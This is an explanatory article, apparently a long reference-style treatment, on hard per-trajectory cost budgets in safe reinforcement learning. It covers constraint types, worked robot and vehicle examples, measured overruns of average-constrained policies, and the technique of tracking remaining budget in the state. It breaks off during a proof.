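# Hard per-trajectory budgets in safe reinforcement learning

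## What does it mean to limit the cost of every run?

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act for reward while keeping some harm or expense within limits. This harm or expense, called the cost, may be damage to a robot, time spent above a speed limit, or fuel used. A run, also called a trajectory or an episode, is one complete pass through a task from start to finish. Most methods limit the average cost over many runs. A hard per-trajectory budget is stricter because it requires every run that can occur to stay within a fixed cost.

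### States, actions and averages

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns a good way of acting in its environment by trial and error. At each step, it observes a state, performs an action, receives a number called the reward and moves to a new state (Buffet, Pietquin and Weng, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2020).

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after that action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. If the agent knows $P$ and $r$, it has a planning problem and can in principle calculate what to do. Otherwise, it must learn from its runs.

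A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent chooses its action from what it has observed. The rule may itself involve chance ("go left with probability one quarter"). Even under a fixed policy two runs can turn out differently, because the environment draws each next state at random, and so the standard aim is an average. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over a run of $H$ steps:

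$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

Nobody has to list every possible run to find that policy. Let $V^*_t(s)$ be the best expected reward still to come from state $s$ at step $t$. It obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation:

$$V^*_t(s)=\max_a\Big(r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*_{t+1}(s')\Big),\qquad V^*_H(s)=0.$$

The expression in the large brackets is the action value, usually written $Q$. It is the immediate reward plus the probability-weighted average value of the next state. One computes these values backwards from the last step, where there is no reward left to earn.

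A delivery robot at the edge of a yard can cross it or take the road around. If it crosses, it has a 0.9 probability of reaching the far side, a state worth 10, and a 0.1 probability of getting stuck in debris, a state worth 0. If it takes the road, it always arrives, but late, and the arrival is worth 8. Crossing has the value $0.9\times 10+0.1\times 0=9$, so the robot should cross. If the robot instead starts one step earlier, at a depot, and the drive to the yard has a reward of −1, the value of the depot is $-1+9=8$. This number doesn't show the one-in-ten chance of getting stuck, but the omission is harmless as long as only average reward matters.

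### Adding a cost

Getting stuck may also damage the robot. A constrained Markov decision process gives each step a cost $c(s,a)$, separate from the reward, and sets a budget $B$ for the total cost. The environment may draw the cost at random, just as it draws the next state. Subtracting the damage from the reward instead would require choosing its weight relative to deliveries, and at any finite weight, enough deliveries would outweigh any amount of damage.

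*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the everyday example of an electric car that must use less energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charging station. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, use simulated running tasks in which the cost is 1 at every step where the robot exceeds a speed threshold and 0 otherwise. A run has at most 1,000 steps and the budget is 25, so the robot may exceed the threshold on at most 25 steps. In both cases the problem is the total over the run, not any single step. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that in many applications it is more natural to define safety over the whole run than over particular states and actions.

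The total cost of a run is $C=\sum_t c_t$. Because $C$ varies from run to run, "keep $C$ within $B$" could mean several things.

### Four constraints on one total

The average-cost constraint is the commonest:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi(C)\le B.$$

Constraining expected cost is popular because expected cost has the same form as expected reward, so the same Bellman recursion evaluates both. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the two can therefore be combined into a single weighted sum and optimised with ordinary reinforcement learning. These Lagrangian methods maximise $J_R(\pi)-\lambda(\mathbb{E}_\pi(C)-B)$, raising the penalty weight $\lambda$ when the average cost is above the budget $B$ and lowering it when the average is below. Expected cost is also the sum, over all states and actions, of the expected number of visits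 in a run times the cost per visit. Because this sum is linear in the visit counts, a linear program can find the best policy when the transition probabilities are known.

A limit on expected cost does not cap the cost of each run. A policy that incurs a cost of 10 in every run has the same expected cost as one that incurs 100 in one run out of ten and nothing in the rest, so both change the penalty weight in the same way. The limit does restrict how often high costs can occur. If costs are never negative and their mean is at most 25, at most a quarter of runs can cost 100 or more. But it doesn't determine which runs those are or how far above 100 their costs go.

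A chance constraint limits how often overruns happen, an overrun being a run whose total cost exceeds the budget:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi(C>B)\le\delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is a tolerated probability, say 0.05. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) explains that the probability of an overrun depends on how costs combine within a run, which expected visit counts do not record. The problem therefore loses its linear structure, and the set of policies that satisfy the constraint is in general not convex, so a mixture of two acceptable policies may not be acceptable. Another drawback is that the constraint does not measure the size of an overrun, so a run that exceeds the budget counts the same whether its total cost is 26 or 26,000.

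This blindness to size is why Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, also study a limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR). CVaR is the average cost of the worst stated fraction $\alpha$ of runs, for instance the worst tenth:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_{\nu}\Big(\nu+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big(\max(C-\nu,\,0)\big)\Big)\le B.$$

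The number $\nu$ is a threshold. The formula takes the average excess above it, scales that up because only a fraction $\alpha$ of runs lies in the tail, and adds the threshold back. The result is smallest when $\nu$ is set where the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs begins. (Some authors, including Chow and Ghavamzadeh's group, write $\alpha$ for the confidence level, so their 0.9 corresponds to 0.1 here.) *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lists portfolio losses, severe side effects of a treatment and a robot's collision risk among the uses of this measure.

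The hard budget, or almost-sure constraint, drops the tolerance altogether:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi(C\le B)=1.$$

In an MDP with finitely many states, actions and possible costs, and runs of bounded length, "with probability one" means "in every run that can occur", that is, every run with a probability above zero, however small. With continuous quantities, a limit that holds with probability one may still be broken in a set of runs with total probability zero, which makes no practical difference.

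A policy that satisfies the hard budget also satisfies the other constraints at the same $B$. If no run costs more than 25, then the mean cost and the average over any worst fraction of runs are also at most 25, and the chance of an overrun is zero. Satisfying one of the other constraints does not, in general, guarantee the hard budget. The hard budget is a chance constraint with $\delta=0$, and the CVaR constraint approaches it as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero, but requiring that overruns never happen, rather than almost never, gives the agent a different kind of problem.

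Suppose the robot at the yard incurs a cost of 1,000 if it gets stuck. Crossing then has an expected cost of 100, four times a budget of 25. Under the average-cost constraint, the robot can still cross in a randomly chosen quarter of its runs, which brings the mean cost down to exactly 25. The hard budget rules this out, because even a rare crossing can end in the debris. It would still rule out crossing if the yard were cleared until the chance of getting stuck was one in a million. The robot has to take the road and accept a reward of 8 instead of 9. Wachi and colleagues expect that constraints that must hold with probability one will usually bring more safety and less reward.

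### When costs can be negative

A hard budget on the total allows the agent to overspend in the middle of a run if it earns the excess back by the end. For some resources that makes no sense. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, consider a vehicle whose cost is the fuel it burns and whose budget is the capacity of its tank. A refuelling stop has a negative cost. With a tank of 50 litres, a leg that burns 60 and then a refill of 40 add up to a total of 20, well within budget, but the vehicle stopped before it reached the pump. "A car cannot run on expected or future gas", as McMahan and Zhu put it. They therefore require the running total to stay within the budget at every moment:

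$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{k}c_t\le B\ \text{ for every step } k\Big)=1.$$

The anytime constraint requires the running total of costs to stay within the budget at every moment of a run. It always implies the hard budget, since it also covers the last moment. If costs are never negative, the two constraints are equivalent, because the running total can never fall and so a run that ends within the budget was within it throughout.

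When costs are never negative, a limit on the whole run is equivalent to a limit on each step that tightens as costs accumulate. Let $b_t$ be the remaining budget, with $b_0=B$ and $b_{t+1}=b_t-c_t$. The total stays within $B$ exactly when $c_t\le b_t$ at every step. Wachi and colleagues prove the discounted version, in which the cost at step $t$ is multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. The update is then $b_{t+1}=(b_t-c_t)/\gamma$, where dividing by $\gamma$ makes the remaining budget slightly larger because later costs count for less.

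Discounting can be misleading when the budget represents a physical quantity. With $\gamma=0.99$, a cost of 100 at step 200 counts as about 13, so it fits within a discounted budget of 25. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues leave discounting out of their chance constraint because, they argue, a future threat in engineering often matters as much as a present one.

Limiting the cost of each step, or the peak cost of a run, is different from limiting the run's total cost. A thousand steps at cost 1 never exceed a peak of 1, but they add up to 1,000. Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) study limits on peak cost in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

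### One set of numbers

Tetteh and Fleming give an example where the definitions give different results. Out of 100 runs, 90 have a cost of 0 and 10 have a cost of 100, and the budget is 25. (The robot that always crosses the yard produces these numbers if getting stuck has a cost of 100.) The mean cost is 10, which is within the budget. The worst tenth of runs are the ten with a cost of 100, so their average, the CVaR, is 100. The formula gives the same value, since $\nu+10\times 0.1\times(100-\nu)=100$ for any threshold $\nu$ between 0 and 100, and the result is higher outside that range. One run in ten violates the hard budget. The chance constraint holds at a tolerance of $\delta=0.1$ but not at $\delta=0.05$.

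Three further patterns help to show what each constraint responds to. The figures treat the shares of runs as the true probabilities.

| Cost of 100 runs | Mean | Overruns of a budget of 25 | CVaR, worst tenth | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 cost 0, 10 cost 100 | 10 | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| 90 cost 0, 9 cost 20, 1 costs 60 | 2.4 | 1% | 24 | 60 |
| 99 cost 0, 1 costs 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
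| all cost 25 | 25 | 0% | 25 | 25 |

The second row passes every test except the hard budget, because the worst tenth of its runs is averaged, and nine moderate runs offset the one that costs 60. The third row passes only a chance constraint at 5 per cent. Only the fourth row keeps within the hard budget, but its mean cost is higher than that of the first two. A hard budget therefore does not guarantee a low mean cost, and somebody who pays for the damage caused by a large fleet might reasonably prefer the second row to the fourth. The case for a hard budget is strongest where other runs cannot make up for an overrun, such as when a battery dies far from a charger.

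The gap between mean and tail in trained agents can be large, and its size has to be measured. But measurement cannot establish that a policy will always stay within a hard budget. If a policy overruns once in a thousand runs, a test of 100 runs will show no overrun about nine times out of ten, and a longer test can still miss rarer overruns. A claim about every possible run has to be based on knowledge of the worst that can happen, rather than on averages or counts.

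The robot at the yard can easily use that knowledge because one of its two actions has no bad outcome. In a longer task, an action that incurs no cost now may lead, through a series of unlikely transitions, to a state where every action would exceed the budget. Since the agent doesn't control those transitions, how can it guarantee a bound on every run?

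## How badly can a policy that is safe on average overrun?

Guaranteeing that every run stays within budget usually lowers reward, as it did for the robot that had to take the road. Whether the guarantee is worth the lost reward depends on the consequences of an overrun and on how far single runs go over budget when a constraint limits only the average across runs.

### When one overrun is too many

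Averaging costs over runs is reasonable when harm is proportional to cost and one party bears all the harm, as the owner of a large fleet does, but either condition can fail.

Harm stops being proportional to cost when something fails at a threshold. A car that needs one litre more fuel than its tank holds will not arrive, even if it had fuel left over on other journeys. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives a self-driving car that runs out of fuel and a car that changes lanes at random as examples of what can go wrong under average-cost constraints. These constraints can favour randomised policies, like that of the robot that crosses the yard in a quarter of its runs.

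*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) argues that a 0.99 probability of landing an aircraft safely may not be enough, because an airport with 500 landings a day would have about five failures daily.

Some overruns also end the series of runs that the average is meant to cover. Conventional reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Wachi and colleagues point out that this assumption fails in many practical applications, because an agent cannot recover by itself from a catastrophic action. They list planetary exploration as an extremely safety-critical application. A rover that gets stuck between rocks on its third drive will never make the hundred later drives that would have brought its average down.

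In medicine, each run can affect a different patient, so mild treatment for nine patients does not make up for an overdose in a tenth. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* lists dosage limits in radiation therapy and drug administration among the constraints that must hold at every step. A cap on the total dose over a course of treatment would be a hard budget. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) says that limits on expected cost may be insufficient in clinical use when a rare violation is severe, and that clinician authority and limits on single actions may also be necessary.

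A hard budget protects a patient only if the cost measures the right thing. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) describes testing a simple cost function for sepsis treatment, which assigned a cost of 1 whenever a dose exceeded a fixed maximum. The cost was 1 whether the patient received more than 2,000 or more than 3,000 millilitres of intravenous fluid. It also did not account for the patient's tolerance, although the safe maximum may be zero for a patient who cannot tolerate one of the drugs. A policy could keep this cost at zero in every run and still harm such a patient.

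A hard budget may be excessive where costs add up across runs, as they do for the fleet owner. Sootla and colleagues, who designed their method for hard budgets, say the requirement can be too restrictive in some applications.

A guarantee that holds with high probability may still cover only the average cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, every policy the learner tries has an expected cost within the budget. That probability refers to randomness in the learning process, not to the share of runs that stay within the budget.

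### A task with two actions

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) uses a very small task to work out how large and how frequent overruns can be when the average is exactly on budget. The agent starts in a state with two actions, left and right. Going left earns a reward of 1, causes one unit of damage and leaves the agent where it was. Going right ends the run. A unit of damage stands for one unsafe event, which the same group describes in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) as damage to the system or harm to the agent.

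With a hard budget of 5, the best policy is to go left five times and then right. Every run then has a damage of 5 and a reward of 5.

Now suppose that the constraint is a limit $c$ on the average damage. Castellano and colleagues take the best policy that chooses left with the same probability $p$ at every step. Let $N$ be the number of times the agent goes left before the run ends. It goes left at least $n$ times with probability $p^n$, so

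$$\mathbb{E}(N)=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}p^n=\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Setting this equal to $c$ gives $p=c/(1+c)$.

For $c=5$ the agent goes left with probability 5/6. Its mean damage and mean reward are both 5, the same as under the hard budget. But a run exceeds five units whenever the agent goes left six times in a row, which has the probability

$$\mathbb{P}(N>5)=\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^6\approx 0.335.$$

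About a third of the runs exceed the budget. One run in six ends immediately, with no damage and no reward, and these runs offset the high-damage ones in the average. About 2 per cent of runs exceed 20 units of damage, and about 0.9 per cent exceed 25. Damage averages 17.6 in the worst tenth of runs. It has no upper limit, because any number of lefts in a row has a probability above zero.

These overruns don't raise the mean reward. Each unit of damage comes with one unit of reward, so every policy with a mean damage of 5 has a mean reward of 5, including the policy that always goes left exactly five times. The average limit gives no reason to prefer that policy. Standard methods search for policies that depend only on the current state, because such policies are sufficient when every constraint is on an average. In this task, such a policy has to choose left with a fixed probability.

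One could try to prevent the overruns by lowering $c$ while keeping 5 as the true budget. The share of trajectories that overrun is then $(c/(1+c))^6$, and the mean reward is $c$.

| Average limit $c$ | Probability of going left | Runs with more than 5 units of damage | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.83 | 33% | 5 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 8.8% | 2 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.6% | 1 |
| 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.1% | 0.46 |
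| 0.11 | 0.10 | 1 in a million | 0.11 |

To reduce overruns to one in a million, $p$ must fall to 0.1, which means $c=1/9\approx 0.11$. The agent then gives up about 98 per cent of the reward it could have earned without any overruns. Only $c=0$ eliminates overruns entirely, and then the agent never goes left.

In a second version of the task, going left always earns the reward but causes damage only with probability 0.6. The hard-budget policy now goes left until it has suffered five units of damage. It earns at least 5 in every run and $5/0.6\approx 8.3$ on average. The average-limit policy for $c=5$ goes left with probability $5/5.6\approx 0.89$ and has the same mean reward of 8.3. But its runs vary so much that 43 per cent earn less than 5 and a third still exceed the damage budget.

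### Can another constraint stand in for a hard budget?

McMahan and Zhu prove that optimal or nearly optimal policies under an average-cost or chance constraint can exceed a hard budget by any amount.

The proof uses a task with two steps. In the first step, every action costs either the whole budget $B$ or nothing, with equal probability. In the second step, the agent can take a large reward $x$ at cost $B$, or do nothing at no cost. An agent with a hard budget takes the reward only if the first step cost nothing, so it earns $x/2$ on average and every run costs exactly $B$.

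Under an average limit of $B$, the first step uses $B/2$ in expectation, so the agent can take the reward with probability one half, whatever the first step cost. This policy also earns $x/2$ on average, but a quarter of its runs cost $2B$.

McMahan and Zhu enlarge the overruns by making the first cost rarer and higher, $B/(2q)$ with probability $q$. Its expected value is still $B/2$, so the same policy satisfies the average limit. With $B=25$ and $q=0.001$, one run in 2,000 has a total cost of 12,525.

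This step of the proof is weak because, when $q$ is below one half, the first cost is unavoidable and exceeds the budget by itself, so no policy could have respected the hard budget in that task. The argument works if the agent instead chooses between a zero-cost action that earns nothing and a rewarding action that costs $M$ with probability $B/M$. The rewarding action has an expected cost of $B$ however large $M$ is, so an average limit of $B$ allows the agent to take it in every run. When the cost occurs, it exceeds the budget by $M-B$, which can be arbitrarily large, even though the agent could have avoided the overrun by taking the zero-cost action.

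A chance constraint would also permit the rewarding action if the probability of the high cost were within the tolerance $\delta$. McMahan and Zhu add that because the constraint ignores the size of an overrun, the agent has no reason to avoid further cost once a run has exceeded its budget. They object similarly to methods that end a run as soon as it exceeds its budget. The agent keeps the reward it has earned up to then, so a final, very high-cost action can still be worth taking.

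Keeping the more convenient average constraint but lowering its limit can reduce overruns, but it also reduces reward. In the original two-step task with $B=25$, the first step uses 12.5 in expectation, so an average limit of 15 lets the agent take the reward with probability 0.1. It then earns $0.1x$ on average, compared with $0.5x$ under the hard budget, and 5 per cent of its runs still use 50. Overruns disappear only when the limit is 12.5, where the agent never takes the reward. Since $x$ can be any number, the loss can be arbitrarily large.

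Under a chance constraint, lowering the budget can make the agent take a reward only in the runs where doing so exceeds the true budget. Suppose that the first step costs $B$ with probability 0.05 and that the tolerance is also 0.05. If the designer lowers the budget below $B$, the runs in which the first step costs $B$ are already overruns, and they use up the tolerance. The agent then takes the reward in those runs, at a total cost of $2B$. It declines the reward in the other 95 per cent of runs, even though taking it would stay within the true budget. It earns $0.05x$, while a policy that respected the hard budget would earn $0.95x$.

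McMahan and Zhu's result rules out a general method for turning one kind of constraint into the other. It concerns specially constructed tasks, so it doesn't establish how large overruns are in more ordinary ones.

### Overruns in trained policies

Sootla and colleagues found overruns even in a simulated double-pendulum balancing task where only the starting position was random. They trained policies with two standard methods that limit average cost, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and a Lagrangian version of TRPO. Both methods produced policies that pursued the task from some starting positions and kept the cost low from others. The average cost was within the budget, but the cost varied greatly between runs, and some runs resembled those of an agent trained without any constraint. The researchers had designed the task so that doing it well incurred a cost, which encourages policies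 to offset high-cost runs with low-cost ones. Some runs also went over budget in a simpler pendulum task, with CPO and with Lagrangian versions of three algorithms.

Tetteh and Fleming measured such overruns across a wider set of tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In its navigation tasks, a robot has to complete an assignment, such as reaching a goal, in an area full of hazards, and it incurs costs at each step where it violates a safety rule. They tested five methods that constrain expected cost: CPO, FOCOPS, and Lagrangian versions of SAC, TRPO and PPO. After training, they ran each policy 100 times, each time with a new layout, and averaged the ten highest total costs. The budget was 25.

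| Task | Method | Policies trained | Mean reward | Mean cost | Worst tenth, mean cost | Multiple of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
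| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

The worst tenth of runs had costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. In eight of the nine rows, the mean cost was also above the budget of 25, so training failed to enforce even the average constraint it was meant to. Only CPO on PointGoal1 kept its mean within the budget, but its worst tenth of runs had a cost of 139, and it earned little reward.

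A later experiment in the same study adds two clearer cases, both from a navigation task called PointPush1. A policy type that Tetteh and Fleming built had a mean cost of 20 and a worst-tenth cost of 204. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 and a worst-tenth cost of 76. Both earned almost no reward. The study therefore confirms that a policy can have a mean cost within the budget and still overrun it by a large amount, but its clearest examples are policies that had largely failed at their task. It provides less evidence about policies that do the task well and meet the average limit.

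### Stricter constraints in the navigation tasks

Tetteh and Fleming then tried to bring the worst tenth within the budget by making the constraints stricter. They trained 38 policies, 29 on PointGoal1 and nine on PointButton1, using four families of methods:

- Thirteen policies used a learned prediction of whether the agent could still avoid violations, and most of the variants relied on it to decide when to pursue reward and when to reduce risk.
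- Four policies received the remaining budget as part of the state, with a penalty in place of reward once it fell below zero.
- Twelve policies used a Lagrangian penalty whose weight depended on the tail or the spread of recent costs instead of their mean.
- Nine policies used a prediction of the whole distribution of future costs for each state and action, and the penalty applied to its expensive end.

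All four families failed in the same way. As the penalties grew, reward fell towards zero, but on PointGoal1 the worst-tenth cost stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, the two families that Tetteh and Fleming tested had worst-tenth costs between 200 and 420 and almost no reward. Low reward does not imply low cost in these tasks, because a robot that stalls inside a hazard keeps incurring cost.

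Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot has to go, which would make it hard to penalise danger without also penalising progress. They do not claim to have isolated the cause. Each of the 38 policies came from a single training attempt, and only 17 points on PointGoal1, including one for an unconstrained policy, have all the measurements. The family with the budget in its state had only four settings on one task, which is little evidence for judging it.

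It is also unclear whether any policy could have kept within the budget on every layout. But when Tetteh and Fleming placed eight hazards in PointGoal1, the 34 per cent of runs that stayed within the budget earned an average reward of 27.7, slightly more than the average over all runs.

That figure comes from a series of experiments that varied the number of hazards and trained one policy for each setting. With one, four and eight hazards, the mean reward stayed near 27 while the mean cost of the worst tenth of runs rose from 41 to 82 and then to 177. With sixteen hazards, the reward fell to 6.8 and the worst-tenth cost reached 397. The policy trained with two hazards did not fit this pattern. It earned no reward and kept 94 per cent of its runs within the budget, yet its worst tenth cost 116 on average.

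The policy trained with one hazard is perhaps the most informative of them. It did its task well, earning 27.9, but 10 of its 100 runs went over the budget. The other 90 were within it, so the policy's mean cost was at most $0.9\times 25+0.1\times 40.9\approx 26.6$, which means it met the average limit or came close to it.

### Better results in locomotion

The results were much better in four locomotion tasks, which simulate running with a speed threshold. Tetteh and Fleming's method, OQ-SAC, penalises the high end of the predicted cost distribution and explores actions that look promising but uncertain. They counted a method as safe on a task only if the worst tenth averaged a cost of 25 or less for every trained policy. OQ-SAC passed on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, Walker2d, four of its five policies passed and the other had a worst-tenth average of 28.3.

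On HalfCheetah, policies trained with OQ-SAC earned a return of 2,868 and incurred zero cost in every evaluation run. SAC-Lagrangian earned an average return of 3,255, but its mean cost was 308 and its cost in the worst tenth of runs was 597. However, OQ-SAC failed on all four navigation tasks in the comparison, with costs between 204 and 468 in the worst tenth of runs.

Lowering the average limit also worked in some locomotion experiments. Tetteh and Fleming trained SAC-Lagrangian with an average limit below the true budget of 25, a remedy that can be very wasteful in McMahan and Zhu's examples. With a limit of 10 on HalfCheetah, the worst tenth came within the budget and the policy's reward was 1,693, well below OQ-SAC's. On Hopper, a limit of 5 gave a reward of 1,000, slightly more than OQ-SAC's 877. A lower average limit can therefore be a reasonable choice in some tasks, though these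 comparisons rest on one trained policy per setting. For PPO-Lagrangian on HalfCheetah, none of the limits they tried was low enough.

Tetteh and Fleming attribute the difference to how often a policy can produce runs that are both safe and rewarding. In 200 further runs per policy, an OQ-SAC policy stayed within the budget in every run on HalfCheetah and in 99.5 per cent of runs on Walker2d, with high reward in both. On PointButton1, it stayed within the budget in only 7 per cent of runs. A running robot can lower its cost by slowing down a little, but a robot surrounded by hazards may have no equally easy way to do so.

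The study cannot test that explanation properly. Every locomotion task had at least one method that controlled the worst tenth of runs, and no navigation task did, so the effect of the cost structure cannot be separated from the other differences between the two groups. Most results rest on three trained policies, and each worst-tenth figure rests on only ten runs per policy. Tetteh and Fleming also chose OQ-SAC's penalty weight separately for each task.

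Even the successful results do not show that a policy meets a hard budget. On Walker2d, 99.5 per cent of 200 runs stayed within the budget, but one exceeded it. No run exceeded it on HalfCheetah, though this does not rule out rarer overruns.

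## Why must the agent remember what it has spent?

A policy that depends only on the current state acts the same way regardless of how much of its budget the agent has already used. This does no harm when only averages matter, but under a hard budget it can leave the agent with no reward.

### What the current state leaves out

Suppose a delivery robot has a budget of 4 units of charge. It drives to a depot, which uses 1 or 3 units with equal probability, depending on the wind. At the depot, it can collect a parcel worth 10, which uses another 2 units, or skip the parcel and use none. The state after the drive is "at the depot" whether the drive used 1 unit or 3.

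| Policy at the depot | Cost after a cheap drive | Cost after an expensive drive | Mean cost | Overruns | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always collect | 3 | 5 | 4 | 50% | 10 |
| Never collect | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0% | 0 |
| Collect with probability one half | 1 or 3 | 3 or 5 | 3 | 25% | 5 |
| Collect only if 3 units remain | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0% | 5 |

Always collecting meets an average limit of 4 exactly, but half of the runs exceed the hard budget. A robot that observes only the state can instead collect with probability $p$, but a fraction $p/2$ of its runs will still exceed the budget. Only $p=0$ satisfies the hard budget, and then the robot earns nothing. A robot that tracks its remaining charge can collect after a drive that uses little charge and skip after one that uses a lot, which earns 5 on average. No policy can earn more within the hard budget, because a drive that uses a lot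 of charge leaves too little to collect.

The last two rows have the same mean cost and the same mean reward, and this is no accident. Call a policy memoryless if it depends only on the current state and the step number. For any policy $\pi$, however much history it uses, let $q_t(s,a)$ be the probability that the agent is in state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$. *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the formula for a memoryless policy with the same visit probabilities:

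$$\pi'_t(a\mid s)=\frac{q_t(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}q_t(s,a')}.$$

The proof is by induction. Both policies start in the same state. If they are equally likely to be in each state at step $t$, the formula makes them equally likely to take each action there. The probability of each next state is $\sum_{s,a}q_t(s,a)P(s'\mid s,a)$, so it is also the same for both. Expected reward and expected cost are weighted sums of the $q_t(s,a)$, so they match too. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) relies on the same result for much more general state spaces, with discounted costs.

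Memory therefore brings no gain under an average-cost constraint, but it can prevent overruns. In the third and fourth rows, the robot collects in half of its runs. It chooses by coin flip in the third row, while in the fourth it collects only after drives that used little of the budget.

McMahan and Zhu prove that the loss from forgetting costs can be arbitrarily large. In their two-step task, an agent that records the first cost can earn $x/2$ within the hard budget, but one that does not record it must refuse the reward $x$ every time. Remembering past states and actions does not help, because the task has a single state and the agent's first action does not affect the cost. In longer runs, an agent that fails to record the cost of just one step can lose all of the reward.

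A clock can sometimes replace a record of costs. In the left-right task, Castellano and colleagues point out that a policy that sees only the state, not the step number, can satisfy the hard budget only by always going right, which earns nothing. When every left causes one unit of damage, an agent with a clock can stop after five steps and earn the full 5. When a left causes damage only with probability 0.6, a clock is no longer enough. The agent can safely go left only five times, because every left might cause damage. An agent that counts the damage earns 8.3 on average.

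If costs are never negative, an agent with a budget of zero does not need to remember what it has spent, because its remaining budget is zero throughout every run that complies. The constraint is also equivalent to requiring an average cost of zero, because a cost that is never negative can have a mean of zero only if it is zero with probability one.

### Adding the remaining budget to the state

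The solution is to add the remaining budget $b_t$ to the environment's state $s_t$, giving the augmented state $(s_t,b_t)$. Each cost is subtracted from the budget as it occurs.

Let $P(s',c\mid s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ at cost $c$. In the augmented problem, this is the probability of moving from $(s,b)$ to $(s',b-c)$. Including the remaining budget $b$ in the state therefore adds no uncertainty about the environment. McMahan and Zhu instead track the cost so far, $B-b_t$, which contains the same information.

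The depot now corresponds to two augmented states, (depot, 3) and (depot, 1), and a policy can choose a different action in each. Castellano and colleagues study damage that comes in single units. They picture the augmented problem as a stack of copies of the original, one for each value of the remaining budget. Each unit of damage moves the agent down to the next copy. In the bottom copy, where the budget is zero, any further damage is a failure.

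The agent has to observe each cost in time to act on it. If the robot couldn't find out how much charge the drive had used until after leaving the depot, it would have to skip every parcel.

With the larger state, the ordinary Bellman equation works again. Let $V^*_t(s,b)$ be the best expected reward still to come, and set it to minus infinity when $b$ is negative. For $b\ge 0$,

$$V^*_t(s,b)=\max_a\Big(r(s,a)+\sum_{s',c}P(s',c\mid s,a)\,V^*_{t+1}(s',b-c)\Big),\qquad V^*_H(s,b)=0.$$

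The sum covers only possible outcomes. An infinite penalty outweighs any reward, however improbable the overrun, so an equation about averages can enforce a limit on every run. Sootla and colleagues use the same method, but their agent minimises a task cost, so their penalty is plus infinity. If costs can be negative, setting the value to minus infinity whenever the agent is over budget enforces the anytime constraint, while doing so only at the last step enforces a hard budget on the total.

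At the depot with 3 units left, collecting earns 10 and skipping earns 0, so the value is 10. With 1 unit left, collecting would exceed the budget, so the robot must skip and the value is 0. The value at the start is therefore $0.5\times 10+0.5\times 0=5$. By the same calculation, a robot that starts with 5 units can always collect and earns 10, while one that starts with 3 still earns 5. With fewer than 3, no policy is safe because the drive alone may exceed the budget.

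### Why the agent needs no other history

Besides its current state and remaining budget, the agent could remember the order of its costs, the states it has visited and the rewards it has earned. Castellano and colleagues prove in two steps that it can discard this additional information without losing reward.

The original and augmented problems are equivalent for agents that remember everything. We can calculate the remaining budget at every step from the costs in a run, and we can recover the costs from the remaining budgets by subtraction, $c_t=b_t-b_{t+1}$. Each history in one problem therefore corresponds to exactly one history in the other, and a policy can act the same way after both.

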